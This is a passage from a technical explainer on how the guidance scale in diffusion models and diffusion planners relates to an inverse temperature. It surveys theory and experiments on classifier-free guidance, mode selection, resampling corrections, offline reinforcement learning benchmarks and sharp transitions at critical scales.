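The variance v of a realistic prior is unknown, so it is treated as a setting to tune. Damping was tested on a large image generator. When the reward was brightness in one part of the picture, undamped guidance brightened it by removing a welder from the scene, while damped guidance kept the welder and still scored well. Damping did at least as well as averaging over eight samples, with an eighth of the computation per step. These comparisons cover a handful of prompts, and none of the experiments involves trajectories.

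Damping also relies on the correct scale being below β. In the corridor example from the previous section, the correct scale at β = 2 was 4.2 when the plan had a 10 percent chance of going right, so damping would weaken guidance that should be strengthened.

### Choosing between modes

Suppose the prior has two equal, widely separated modes, and every plan in the right mode returns Δ more than every plan in the left. The exact tilt puts probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) on the right mode. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that their sampler lands in the right mode half the time at any guidance scale. The return is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero at every sampled plan and averaging over more samples still gives zero. Generating n plans and keeping the best one gives a plan in the right mode with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, or 94 percent for n = 4. In their simulation,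 it did so 93 percent of the time.

This result doesn't carry over to Diffuser, because the average of a step is not a step. A return predictor trained on noisy plans learns E[J | x], which rises smoothly with R, the probability that the plan ends up in the right mode. During unguided denoising, R wanders with no average drift until it reaches 0 or 1. Mean-return guidance adds an upward drift of sΔ for each unit of variance that R accumulates. R then behaves like a random walk with constant drift, and the standard formula for such a walk gives the chance that it reaches 1 before 0:

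P(right) = (1 − exp(−2sΔp)) / (1 − exp(−2sΔ))

where p is the prior probability of the right mode. The formula assumes perfect networks, fine steps, the standard amount of fresh noise and a return that is constant within each mode.

If p is 1/2, the errors at different noise levels cancel, and the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−sΔ)), which is exactly the tilted distribution with β = s. The errors do not cancel when the modes are unequal. In the corridor example, where p = 0.1 and Δ = 2, the guided planner goes right 34 percent of the time at s = 1, compared with 45 percent for the exact tilt at β = 1. The figures are 55 and 86 percent at s = β = 2, and 86 and nearly 100 percent at s = β = 5.

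The gap is much larger for rare modes. If the right corridor had a prior probability of one in a thousand, the exact tilt would choose it half the time at β ≈ 3.5, but guidance would need s ≈ 173. A planner with 20 denoising steps could not use such a scale, because the derivation of the guided step assumes that each step is small. For a rare mode, guidance at scale s raises the probability about as much as picking the best of 2sΔ unguided plans. In the original corridor example at s = 2, that is the best of eight plans, which takes the right corridor 57 percent of the time.

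Selecting the best sample also accounted for much of the improvement in an image experiment by Dandapanthula and Boffi. They asked for a neon sign with a particular word, and the reward was a vision-language model's judgment of whether the word was legible. The average probability of a legible sign was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance and 0.83 with damping. When they kept the best of 16 images, all three methods scored between 0.90 and 0.91. The experiment used a single prompt and 20 images per method.

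### When the label is simply yes or no

When a label cleanly separates successes from failures, every positive scale defines the same tilted distribution, which consists of the successful plans in their recorded proportions. Yet Frans and colleagues found that the scale still affected performance. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) show how the scale can have an effect.

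Suppose a plan is a single number, successes lie between 1 and 2, and failures are their mirror image between −2 and −1. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, with a deterministic sampler and a large guidance scale s, almost all guided samples end up close to 2. The fraction that end up elsewhere shrinks exponentially with s, but the distance to 2 shrinks only slowly, at about 1/√log s.

This happens because noisy successes and noisy failures overlap. The likelihood of success is therefore not flat at high noise, and guidance pushes the plan away from the failures. The likelihood becomes flat only near the end of denoising. By then a strongly guided plan has gone beyond the edge of the data, and the conditional score brings it back only as far as the edge. The sampler therefore tends to produce the successes least like the failures, even if they are no better than the others.

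A second theorem covers two overlapping classes, with unit variance and means of 1 and −1. With high probability, guided samples for the first class exceed √(s − 1). The peak of the tilted distribution grows much more slowly, roughly as half the logarithm of s. At s = 101, the peak is near 2.5, while √(s − 1) is 10.

The excursion beyond the data also makes the sampler fragile, because a network has learned little about the score there. Chidambaram and colleagues show that for any error size ε, there are distributions and score errors of that size for which a large enough scale sends nearly every sample outside the data. Other errors of the same size are harmless, so a given network may not fail this way. Reducing ε helps little against the harmful errors, because the scale at which they guarantee failure grows roughly as √log log(1/ε), which rises only from 1.4 to 2.3 as ε falls from 10⁻³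 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. As a rule of thumb, Chidambaram and colleagues suggest the largest scale at which samples do not swing away from the data and return, which they tested on synthetic data and images.

The same drift appears in a model with no geometry. Masked diffusion hides parts of a sequence instead of adding Gaussian noise, and generates by revealing them one at a time. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, show that guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly when the sequence has one element, but generally not when it has two. Their formulas apply to a plan of two moves, each left or right. Suppose all four plans are equally common and only right-right fails. The tilted distribution gives each successful plan a probability of 1/3 at every positive scale. The guided sampler generates left-left 44 percent of the time at s = 3,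 approaching 50 percent as s goes to infinity. Guidance amplifies a first move to the left because it is more common among successful plans, even though a first move to the right can succeed just as well if the next move is to the left.

### What classifier-free guidance samples instead

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, describe the stochastic sampler as two alternating operations. Write C for the conditional score and U for the unconditional one, so that the guided score is sC + (1 − s)U. A stochastic step moves twice as far along the score as a deterministic step and then adds noise. Twice the guided score splits into

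C + [(2s − 1)C + (2 − 2s)U]

The first C is the predictor, an ordinary deterministic denoising step for the conditional distribution. The bracket is a guided score with scale 2s − 1. Together with the fresh noise, it forms the corrector, which is one step of Langevin dynamics, a random walk that would eventually settle into the distribution whose score it follows, here the noisy data distribution tilted at 2s − 1. The sampler takes only one such step before the noise level changes, so the walk never settles. In an image generator, Bradley and Nakkiran found that extra corrector steps seemed to strengthen the guidance even though the scale stayed the same.

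They also solve an example in which the unconditional distribution has mean 0 and variance 2, and the conditional one has mean 0 and variance 1. The variances of the samples are:

| s | Tilted distribution | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.002 |

At large scales, the stochastic sampler's variance is about half that of the tilted distribution, matching a tilt at 2s − 1. Mean-return guidance in the quadratic example above has the same factor of two at large s. The deterministic sampler produces a much narrower distribution, matching a tilt at 2^s − 1, or 31 when s is 5. Two planners with the same networks and scale can therefore sample very different distributions if only one adds fresh noise.

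In this example each sampler has an effective scale, because the outputs are all Gaussians with mean zero and can differ only in variance. This is no longer true with two clusters. Bradley and Nakkiran simulated clusters centered at −3 and 3, with a label that selects the left one. The tilted distribution is almost exactly the left cluster for every s of at least 1. Both samplers put their samples further left than that, and the deterministic one also skewed them, so neither output matches the tilted distribution at any other scale.

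Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give an exact formula for the deterministic sampler. The density of its samples is proportional to

(tilted density) · exp(−½·s(s − 1)·D)

where D adds up the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores along the path that leads to the sample, weighted by how fast the noise level changes. When s is above 1, the sampler produces fewer plans than it should whose paths cross regions where the two scores disagree strongly. The factor disappears at s = 0 and s = 1. It also has no effect if the disagreement is the same everywhere, as with two Gaussians that differ only in their means. This is the classifier-free counterpart of a Gaussian prior with a linear return, the case in which ordinary guidance with s = β was exact.

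With a constant scale, the noisiest steps contribute most to D because noise schedules change fastest there. Jiang and Ma therefore weaken the guidance at high noise, as damping also does. They also weaken it near the end of sampling, where score errors matter more. At high scales, this schedule gave image generators a better balance of quality and variety.

A label such as "high return" may cover several modes. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, model this with a conditional distribution made of several Gaussian clusters, all equally far from the center of a single Gaussian that serves as the unconditional distribution. For a deterministic sampler, they find that guidance has two effects:

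- It multiplies each cluster's offset from the center by s, and its variance by s.
- It then reweights the samples by exp(−(s − 1)r²/(2s)), where r is the size of the starting noise relative to its standard deviation.

The reweighting favors whatever the sampler would produce from starting noise of exactly zero. The collapse is limited because (s − 1)/(2s) stays below 1/2 however large s becomes. Large image generators showed both effects. If planners behave the same way, a higher scale would exaggerate what distinguishes each kind of successful plan from the average and favor one kind for reasons unrelated to its return.

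### Restoring an inverse temperature by resampling

Some samplers combine guidance with selection during denoising. They run many samples in parallel and, after each step, copy the promising ones and drop the others. If each sample's weight at a step is exp(change in predicted return/α), the weights multiply over the run, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the total weight is proportional to exp(J/α). Selection therefore contributes an inverse temperature of 1/α.

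Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, asks what guidance adds to this in masked diffusion models of DNA, proteins and small molecules. With unlimited samples, the combination targets the guided sampler's own output distribution multiplied by exp(J/α). Kim proves that this is a tilt of the original prior with inverse temperature

κs + 1/α

up to an error factor, where κ is a positive constant that depends on how the sampler estimates the gradient. This is the most direct support for reading the scale as an inverse temperature, since the two are related by a straight line. But the bound on the logarithm of the error factor also grows in proportion to s, as fast as the term κs itself. The theorem therefore guarantees an accurate inverse temperature only when the scale is small, and the value is exact only at s = 0, where it equals 1/α.

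Kim also describes a correction that removes the dependence on s. If each weight includes the ratio of the prior's probability to the guided sampler's, the target is p·exp(J/α) at every scale. Guidance then affects only how efficiently the sampler finds good candidates, and the selection step alone sets the inverse temperature. Kim leaves the correction out of *VGAS*, which still achieved the highest rewards of the compared methods that do not retrain the generator.

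Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derive a similar correction for classifier-free guidance with Gaussian noise. The guided steps stay as they are. At each step the program adds

½·s(s − 1)·(squared difference between C and U)

to the logarithm of each sample's weight, multiplied by the variance of the fresh noise, and then resamples in proportion to the weights. This is the same squared difference that appears in Jiang and Ma's formula, with the opposite sign, so the weights restore the plans that guidance underproduces. The network has already computed both scores, so each sample costs no more than before. With exact scores, fine steps and unlimited samples, the result is the tilted distribution.

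In one experiment, Skreta and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a cluster of 13 particles at a physical temperature of 2 and sampled it at 0.8, which means raising the learned density to the power 2.5. Multiplying the score by 2.5 without a correction gave particle distances with an error of 0.189, measured against reference samples. The correction cut the error to 0.048, below the 0.103 for a model trained directly at the lower temperature.

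The full correction was harder to apply to images. In a large image generator, a few samples received nearly all the weight, and the batch filled with almost identical pictures. Shrinking the weights and resampling during only part of the process restored variety, but the guarantee no longer holds with these changes. On prompts that asked for two objects in two different colors, the share of correct images rose from 16 percent with ordinary guidance to 28 percent with the corrected sampler. However, the corrected sampler processed about 64 candidates for each distinct image, so extra computation may explain some of the gain.

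A planner could run the same correction on a batch of plans, and a 32-step plan for a simple robot has far fewer dimensions than an image. Near-identical plans would also be less of a problem, since the robot executes only one. But if the whole batch descends from one early sample, that sample determines the choice between corridors, and the planner's choices over many runs may still not match the tilted distribution.

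## What happens to return when the scale is raised in experiments?

In most experiments, return rises with the guidance scale up to a point, then falls. The best scale ranges from about 1 to 15, depending on the method and the data, and for some tasks it is the highest value tested. Most of the measured curves come from methods that guide a single action instead of a whole plan. Single actions are quicker to generate, and changes in return are easier to interpret without a planning horizon.

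### One training run, many scales

Frans and colleagues provide the fullest set of measurements, all with single actions. They use classifier-free guidance with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to data. The guidance formula is the same as in diffusion. Because the scale is set only when the trained network generates an action, one training run is enough to measure return at many scales. In advantage-weighted regression, the temperature is part of the training objective, so each new value requires another training run.

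They also prove that this kind of guidance improves the policy in the ideal case. In a given state, let π₀(a) be the probability of action a in the recorded behavior, and let A(a) be its advantage. Multiplying π₀(a) by f(A(a)) and normalizing gives a new policy whose expected return is at least that of the recorded behavior, where f is any bounded function that is never negative and never decreases.

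The proof uses the fact that if two quantities both increase with a third, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages (Chebyshev's sum inequality). Reweighting by f therefore cannot lower the average advantage in any state, and a standard result in reinforcement learning extends this to the whole task. Raising f to the power s preserves its properties, so the guarantee holds at every scale. The exponential is only one possible f, so the improvement does not depend on the scale being an inverse temperature.

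The theorem compares each guided policy only with the unguided one. Return can still fall as the scale rises, even when the advantages and the sampling are exact. This can happen to the robot with two forks from the section on optimal policies if the right-hand path returns 1.1 instead of 1. Going left still leads to a second fork, where one branch returns 2 and the other 0, and the recorded robots still split evenly at both forks. Going left therefore returns 1 on average in the recordings, slightly less than going right.

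With f = exp(A), the expected return is 1.05 at s = 0, peaks at about 1.49 near s = 2.2, and then falls toward 1.1. At a moderate scale, the robot still goes left fairly often and almost always takes the good branch at the second fork. At a very large scale, it always goes right, because the advantages are based on recorded robots that chose badly later on. A drop in return at high scale therefore doesn't prove that the sampler has failed.

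### Reaching a goal

Some of their experiments need no estimate of advantage. A goal-conditioned policy learns to predict the recorded action from the current state and a state that the robot reached later. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies π₀(a) by P(goal | a), the chance of reaching the goal after taking action a. Ordinary goal-conditioned imitation is therefore guidance at s = 1, and at other scales the target is

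π₀(a) · P(goal | a)^s

In the ideal case, the scale s is an inverse temperature here, because P^s equals exp(s·log P), but it multiplies the logarithm of the probability of success instead of the return. If one action is twice as likely as another to reach the goal, guidance multiplies its relative weight by 2 at s = 1 and by 8 at s = 3, whether the two probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.002 and 0.001. This may be why s = 3 could be used for every task, while Diffuser's scale varied a thousandfold.

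The tasks come from OGBench, a collection of simulations in which robots cross mazes or handle objects. The table gives success rates in percent for some of them. At s = 0 the policy does not depend on the goal.

| Task | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze, giant | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Point maze, teleport | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Ant maze, medium | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 2 | 8 | 19 |
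| One cube, from camera images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Two cubes, from camera images | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Several objects, from camera images | 7 | 25 | 40 |

Raising the scale from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on 17 of the 24 tasks, lowered it on 3 and left it unchanged on 4. Many of these changes are small compared with the variation between training runs. For example, the success rate on the teleport maze fell from 46 to 41, with standard deviations of 4 and 8. The average success rate at s = 3 was never below the rate at s = 0, which agrees with the theorem.

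The gains were larger when one guided policy chose a subgoal and another chose the actions to reach it. Guidance at both levels raised success from 14 to 38 percent in the giant ant maze and from 23 to 64 percent in the medium humanoid maze. In the large point maze, however, it cut success from 75 to 57 percent.

Frans and colleagues found that success generally rose with the guidance scale, but on some tasks it fell past a certain point. They think this happened because the policy had moved too far from the data.

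### A label that should make the scale irrelevant

Tasks with rewards use the yes-or-no label described in the first section. With this label, the ideal policy is the same at every positive scale and consists of the recorded actions with nonnegative advantage, in their recorded proportions. In practice, however, changing the scale affected the results.

Later experiments let us estimate how much. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) compares its method with several others, including guidance with the yes-or-no label and plain imitation of the actions with positive advantage. With ideal networks, the last two methods would give essentially the same policy. The table shows their average success rates in percent.

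| Tasks | Imitation of better actions | Guidance with the yes-or-no label | Scale used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 75.7 | 84.9 | 2 |
| Two cubes | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Scene | 89.9 | 92.9 | 2 |
| Puzzle | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One block | 75.1 | 77.9 | 10 |
| Two blocks | 55.4 | 76.5 | 15 |
| Chamber | 48.7 | 61.8 | 5 to 15 |

The effect ranges from nothing to 21 points. Lucky choices of scale are unlikely to explain it, because Zhou and Levine picked each scale on four training runs and reported results from ten new ones. But the two methods train their networks differently, which could account for part of the gap. The puzzle scores and their margins of error match on all five tasks, so they may come from the same runs.

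The first four rows use OGBench recordings, in which scripts pursue random goals. The other three use OCBench recordings, which come from nearly expert policies, and their best scales are much higher. Three of the six OCBench tasks did best at 15, the largest scale tried, so return might have kept rising at larger scales. Nearly all the recorded actions in OCBench are good, so the conditional and unconditional policies may differ so little that guidance needs a large scale to have much effect.

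The result of Chidambaram and colleagues in the previous section may explain the anomaly. With a deterministic sampler like the one used here, a high scale favors the successes least like the failures. If advantage keeps rising in that direction, the action improves, even though the label does not mark it as better.

The network may also blur the boundary between the two labels. If it learns that one action has a 90 percent chance of a positive label and another has a 60 percent chance, a higher scale would favor the first. This would tilt sampling toward actions the network is more confident have a positive label, rather than toward higher return.

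The choice of network also affects the result. Frans and colleagues got better performance, and could usually raise the scale further, with one network for all the labels than with a separate network for each. The two designs would behave identically if their scores were exact, so the benefit of a higher scale depends partly on how the network extrapolates.

The same label appears in their comparison with advantage-weighted regression. They write that the guidance scale and the temperature play the same role, trading closeness to the data against reward. In the ideal case, though, only the temperature should matter. At a low enough temperature, weighted regression would choose the best recorded action in each state, while guidance would still sample from all actions at or above average. This should favor weighted regression, but the measured curves had the opposite order, with guidance reaching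 the higher maximum.

Part of the reason is that in weighted training, a few actions with very large weights dominate each batch, so most of the data contribute little. The guided network gives every example the same weight. With the same value estimates and the same kind of generative model, guidance beat weighted regression on 14 of 17 tasks, tied on 1 and lost on 2. Each method used the best of a few settings for each task, with four training runs. In one of the losses, the large point maze, guidance scored 75 percent and weighted regression scored 98.3 percent. The standard deviation for guidance was 43.3, which is what three perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

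### Aiming at the tilted distribution

A yes-or-no label discards information about how good an action is. The obvious replacement is to label actions with their advantage and request a high one, but ordinary classifier-free guidance then has the wrong target. Suppose the training labels equal the advantage plus Gaussian noise of variance σ_y². Zhou and Levine show that guidance toward a requested advantage y multiplies the recorded policy by

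exp(−s(y − A)² / (2σ_y²))

This factor is largest when the advantage A equals the requested value y. If the requested advantage is 1, an action with advantage 2 is penalized as heavily as one with advantage 0. A higher scale therefore makes the policy match the request more closely instead of favoring actions with higher return.

Their method, Advantage Guidance, uses two labels, a high one y₊ and a low one y₋. It adds s times the difference between the score conditioned on y₊ and the score conditioned on y₋. The A² terms in the two exponents cancel, leaving a weight of exp(βA) with

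β = s(y₊ − y₋) / σ_y²

The result is the KL-regularized optimum for a single action, with the scale proportional to the inverse temperature (1/β in the paper's notation). One of the paper's experiments supports the formula, because different pairs of labels performed about equally well once each had its own best scale, as they should if only the product s(y₊ − y₋) matters.

The noise term fits less well. Their settings are y₊ = 1 and y₋ = −1, with σ_y = 0.1 on OGBench and 0.01 on OCBench, and the best scales lie between 1 and 4. For these values, the formula gives an inverse temperature β of 200 to 500 on OGBench and 30,000 to 80,000 on OCBench. Advantage is measured in standard deviations across eight actions in the same state, so at β = 200 the policy would almost always take the best action. They also report that σ_y = 0 works well, although the formula would then make β infinite.

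The formula describes finished actions, and Zhou and Levine treat its use on noisy ones as an approximation. A short calculation suggests why σ_y matters so little. Suppose that, given a noisy action x, the advantage of the clean action is Gaussian with mean E[A | x] and a constant variance v. The guidance is then

s(y₊ − y₋) / (v + σ_y²) · ∇E[A | x]

At high noise, v is close to 1, so their labels give mean-return guidance with a strength of about 2s rather than 200s. The strength approaches the formula's value only near the end of denoising, and their sampler takes only ten steps. The scale still sets how strongly the sampler pushes toward advantage, but the β in the formula does not describe the resulting policy.

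The method averaged 79.3 percent on the puzzle, compared with 1.5 percent for guidance with the yes-or-no label, and led that method by 11 to 18 points in each group of OCBench tasks. It did worse on the scene tasks, at 86.0 percent compared with 92.9, mainly because of one task where it succeeded 38 percent of the time compared with 77. Raising the scale too far usually lowered performance, and Zhou and Levine leave the problem of keeping guidance stable at larger scales to future work.

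Much of the improvement comes from training rather than from the guidance formula. In earlier policies conditioned on advantage, the label mostly had little effect. Switching it from low to high advantage changed the actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. A larger multiplier cannot help much if the conditional and unconditional policies are nearly the same. The new method trains the conditional network to correct an unconditional one, and adds seven generated actions, with estimated advantages, for every recorded action. With this network, ordinary guidance and even conditioning on a high advantage without guidance performed about as well as the two-label method on OGBench. On OCBench the two-label method was clearly better, since a high advantage label there may fall outside the training data.

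Guidance that samples the right distribution at s = 1 can also produce higher returns at a higher scale. Lu and colleagues used scales of up to 10 with their contrastive method. In *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tagle, Ruiz-del-Solar and Tobar train one diffusion model to generate an action together with its weight, the factor that should multiply the action's probability in the recorded data. The gradient of the logarithm of the predicted weight is exact guidance at a scale of 1. In their tests, returns were poor at scales below 5, best at about 10 to 15, and lower again above 20.

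The higher scale may be compensating for a weak target, so this doesn't necessarily mean that exact sampling produces bad actions. The weight that Tagle and colleagues use on D4RL lies between 1 − e and e, where e is a setting below 1. If e is 0.9, the best action's weight is at most 9 times the worst's, so the exact target at s = 1 is only a mild improvement on the data.

### Subgoals and whole plans

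Published curves are rarer for longer plans. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a case between a single action and a trajectory. Its model generates one future state as a subgoal, and a separate policy chooses the actions to reach it. Classifier-free guidance steers the subgoal toward the final goal without a value function. Success rose as the scale increased from 1, peaked between 3 and 5, and then declined. This resembles the results for goal-directed actions, although a subgoal can also fail because the lower-level policy cannot reach it.

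For planners that generate whole trajectories, the meaning of "scale" varies. Janner and colleagues reported tuned settings for Diffuser, not a curve of return against scale. *On the Guidance of Flow Matching* (2025) tests several kinds of guidance on Diffuser-style planning in the D4RL locomotion tasks. For one estimator of exact guidance, it tunes only the multiplier on the return, which corresponds to β, with values from 0.2 to 5. For another, it tunes both that multiplier and a separate one on the finished guidance term, which corresponds to s, each from 0.1 to 10. If both vary, the best score belongs to a pair of values, and s = β is no longer the right comparison, because exact guidance has s = 1 for any β.

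*Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* (2026) follows the same planning setup and is divided in the same way, with some methods searching over guidance scales and schedules and others over multipliers on the reward. Two papers that plot return against "scale" could therefore be varying different quantities.

*Policy-Guided Diffusion* (Jackson, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) tests a range of scales for whole trajectories, but it guides toward another policy instead of toward return. The method generates artificial experience for training that policy, so the guidance raises the probability of the actions the policy would choose. As the scale increased, this probability rose steadily for each of three policies, including a random one and an expert one. The paper compares return only at scales of 0 and 1. Guidance raised the average locomotion score from 41.1 to 49.5 for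 agents trained with one learning algorithm, but only from 47.0 to 47.9 with another. A steady rise in the guided quantity is therefore weak evidence of how much return will improve.

Their scale sets how far the actions move at each step, so it is also not an inverse temperature in the usual sense. The program rescales the gradient to length 1 before multiplying it by the scale. Doubling every log-probability would therefore change nothing, although it would double the tilt in an exact method.

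*Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Huang, Balim and colleagues, 2025) tests return guidance on plans more directly, using a diffusion model to plan 11 steps of states and actions for a four-legged robot. The target is p(τ)·exp(λR(τ)), restricted to plans that satisfy set constraints, where R is a reward chosen after training and λ is the scale. With a reward for low energy use, the real robot used about 20 percent less energy. With a reward for keeping its body 15 centimeters above the ground, the robot lowered its body from 25 centimeters to 18.

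The robot stopped between its usual height and the requested one, as one would expect from a compromise between prior and reward. But Huang and colleagues only compare guidance on and off, so their results don't show whether a larger λ would have closed the gap or made the robot fall. In the simulated comparisons, they also kept the robot's ability to follow speed commands to at least 97 percent of the unguided planner's, which excludes any gain in reward that comes from walking badly.

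### Less noise and more candidates

Two other settings can raise return without changing the guidance scale: the amount of fresh noise the sampler adds as it denoises, and the number of candidates the planner selects from. Ajay and colleagues reduced the noise to get better plans.

Guidance and noise have different effects in a simple case where a plan is a single number with a standard normal prior, the return is linear, and the denoising steps are small. Guidance shifts the average plan and leaves the variance at 1. Multiplying the variance of the noise added at each denoising step by a factor b below 1 reduces the variance of the plans to b and leaves the average return unchanged.

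The effects of reducing the noise and raising the guidance scale are harder to tell apart when the return is highest at a target g, as with J = −(x₀ − g)². The average return is then −(μ − g)² − σ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of x₀. Less noise lowers the variance and so raises the average return, even though the sampler never uses the return. If an experiment changed the noise and the scale together, readers could attribute an improvement to guidance when it came only from more consistent plans.

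There is little experimental evidence about noise alone. Frans and colleagues, like Zhou and Levine, use samplers that are deterministic after the starting noise, so they have no fresh noise to reduce. Huang and colleagues tried a deterministic sampler with three denoising steps on their robot, and it failed their tests of walking forward, turning and walking backward. A noisy sampler with almost the same delay (77 milliseconds, compared with 78 for the deterministic one) also failed all three tests, so slow planning could be the cause.

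Their simulations do separate guidance from selection. The table gives penalties for six objectives, where lower is better, with no constraints applied.

| Objective | One unguided plan | Best of 10 unguided | Best of 100 unguided | One guided plan | Best of 100 guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow joint movement | 0.973 | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 0.684 |
| Low joint acceleration | 0.349 | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.267 | 0.249 |
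| Rear legs extended | 0.484 | 0.348 | 0.343 | 0.296 | 0.307 |
| Rear legs bent | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.237 | 0.209 | 0.204 |
| Balance | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.551 |
| Low energy use | 0.825 | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.519 | 0.482 |

One guided plan beats the best of 100 unguided plans on four of the six objectives. Increasing the number of unguided candidates from 10 to 100 adds little. When the objective is to bend the rear legs, selecting the best candidate barely helps, probably because the unguided planner almost never produces that posture. Guidance can push a plan toward something rare, while selection can only choose among plans that the prior generates.

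Guidance appears to achieve less when the planner selects among many candidate plans. It lowers the energy-use penalty by 0.306 with a single plan but by only 0.144 when the planner picks the best of 100. Return plotted against scale will therefore look flatter for such a planner, even if the scale has the same effect on each plan.

The comparison also depends on the data. For single actions, Zhou and Levine found that Advantage Guidance beat selection among a few unguided actions on OGBench but did slightly worse than selection among many. On OCBench, Advantage Guidance did better with every number of candidates they tried. Selection also took more computation, even with only four candidates. For trajectory planners, selection from unguided plans did best overall in Lu and colleagues' design comparison, described in the first section.

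*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the denoiser's random starting noise with samples from a distribution learned after ordinary imitation training. The method outperformed earlier diffusion methods on long D4RL tasks, so changing the starting noise can be another way to increase return, besides guidance and selection.

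## Can behavior jump at a critical scale?

The measured curves in the previous section rise and fall without an obvious break, but most of those experiments tried only a few scales and could have missed a sudden change between two of them. In theory, if returns are bounded, probabilities under the tilted distribution change continuously as β rises. A continuous change can still be steep enough to look like a jump, and real samplers have thresholds that this theory doesn't account for.

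### Why the ideal dial has no break

The probability of any event A, such as "the plan takes the left corridor", is

q_β(A) = E_p[1_A·exp(βJ)] / E_p[exp(βJ)]

where 1_A is 1 for plans in A and 0 for all others. Expanding the exponentials turns the numerator and the denominator into power series in β. If the size of J never exceeds M, the k-th term of each series is at most (|β|M)^k/k!, so both series converge for every β. The denominator is always positive, so the ratio is a smooth function of β, without jumps or kinks.

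There is also a limit on how fast a probability can change. Its derivative with respect to β is the covariance of 1_A and J under q_β, just as the derivative of expected return is the variance. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, which here gives

|dq_β(A)/dβ| ≤ (J_max − J_min)/4

If returns lie between 0 and 1, raising β from 2 to 2.4 changes no probability by more than 10 percentage points. But total reward usually grows with the length of the plan, so this limit is higher for longer plans. The limit does not apply to unbounded returns, because the tilted distribution can cease to exist at a finite β.

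### Two routes over N steps

Suppose every plan follows one of two routes for N steps. Each step on the better route has 0.5 nats less prior log-probability than a step on the usual route, and earns 0.25 more reward. The odds of the better route against the usual one are

exp(N(0.25β − 0.5))

These odds are even at β = 2 for every N, but they change more steeply around that point in longer plans. The table gives the better route's share, including for N = 32, the length of Diffuser's locomotion plans.

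| β | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 0.03% | 0.0% |
| 1.8 | 38% | 17% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 62% | 83% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 92% | 99.97% | 100% |

The share rises from 10 to 90 percent as β increases by about 17.6/N, which is 1.8 for N = 10 and 0.18 for N = 100. The curve is smooth for any finite N, and the share jumps from 0 to 1 at β = 2 only in the limit of infinite N.

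Physicists describe phase transitions, such as boiling, in the same way. The free energy of a finite system is a smooth function of temperature, and a true break appears only as the system becomes infinitely large. Here the number of steps takes the place of the number of particles. If the usual route has a return of zero and nearly all the prior probability, then

(1/N)·log Z_β ≈ (1/N)·log(1 + exp(N(0.25β − 0.5)))

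As N grows, this approaches 0 for β below 2 and 0.25β − 0.5 for β above 2. Its slope in β is the expected return per step, which jumps from 0 to 0.25 at β = 2.

A jump requires an early choice to determine the route for all later steps; a long plan alone is not enough. If the robot could choose between the routes afresh at every step, the better route's share of the steps would go from 49 percent at β = 1.8 to 51 percent at β = 2.2, however long the plan. If each change of route lowers the prior log-probability by 2 nats, the share in an infinitely long plan goes from 41 to 59 percent over the same range. A chain of magnets that interact only with their neighbors likewise has no phase transition above zero temperature, because reversing every magnet beyond a given point takes only a finite amount of energy.

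How sudden the change looks also depends on whether the designer sets β or a KL budget. For N = 100, the KL divergence from the prior is 0.3 nats at β = 1.8 and 49.6 nats at β = 2.2. A designer who sets a KL budget, as Peters and colleagues did, could stop anywhere in between. A budget of 24.3 nats gives each route half the plans. Similarly, water at its boiling point stays at one temperature while added heat gradually turns it to steam.

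### Would a real planner show the jump?

Such a sharp switch depends on very small prior probabilities. For N = 100, the better route has a prior probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so no dataset would contain it, and the diffusion model would have to assemble it from pieces of other trajectories. An error of 0.05 nats per step in the model's log-probability would move the switch by 0.2 in β, which is more than the width of the transition. A designer could therefore know that the planner will switch abruptly without knowing the value of β at which it will happen.

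For ordinary mean-return guidance, the earlier formula for two separated modes puts the even split between the routes at s ≈ 21 when N = 10, instead of 2. When N = 32, the even split is at s ≈ 385,000, far outside the range where the sampler's small-step approximation holds. The better route's share also rises gradually, taking about a 22-fold increase in s to go from 10 to 90 percent when that route is rare, whatever the length of the plan. A Diffuser-style planner would therefore probably keep to the usual route at every practical scale, even though the ideal tilt switches abruptly at β = 2.

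### Paths that stay and paths that leave

Physicists have studied a closer analogue of a long plan, a single random path whose typical shape changes abruptly. *Dynamical phase transition in drifted Brownian motion* (2018) defines a dynamical phase transition as a sudden change in how fluctuations arise in the long-time limit. It models a particle that moves at random while drifting steadily in one direction, and studies how long the particle stays in a fixed interval. In this model, a long time is enough to produce such a transition. An earlier paper on the same model, *A minimal model of dynamical phase transition* (2016), points out that many researchers thought very weak noise or a very large system was also necessary.

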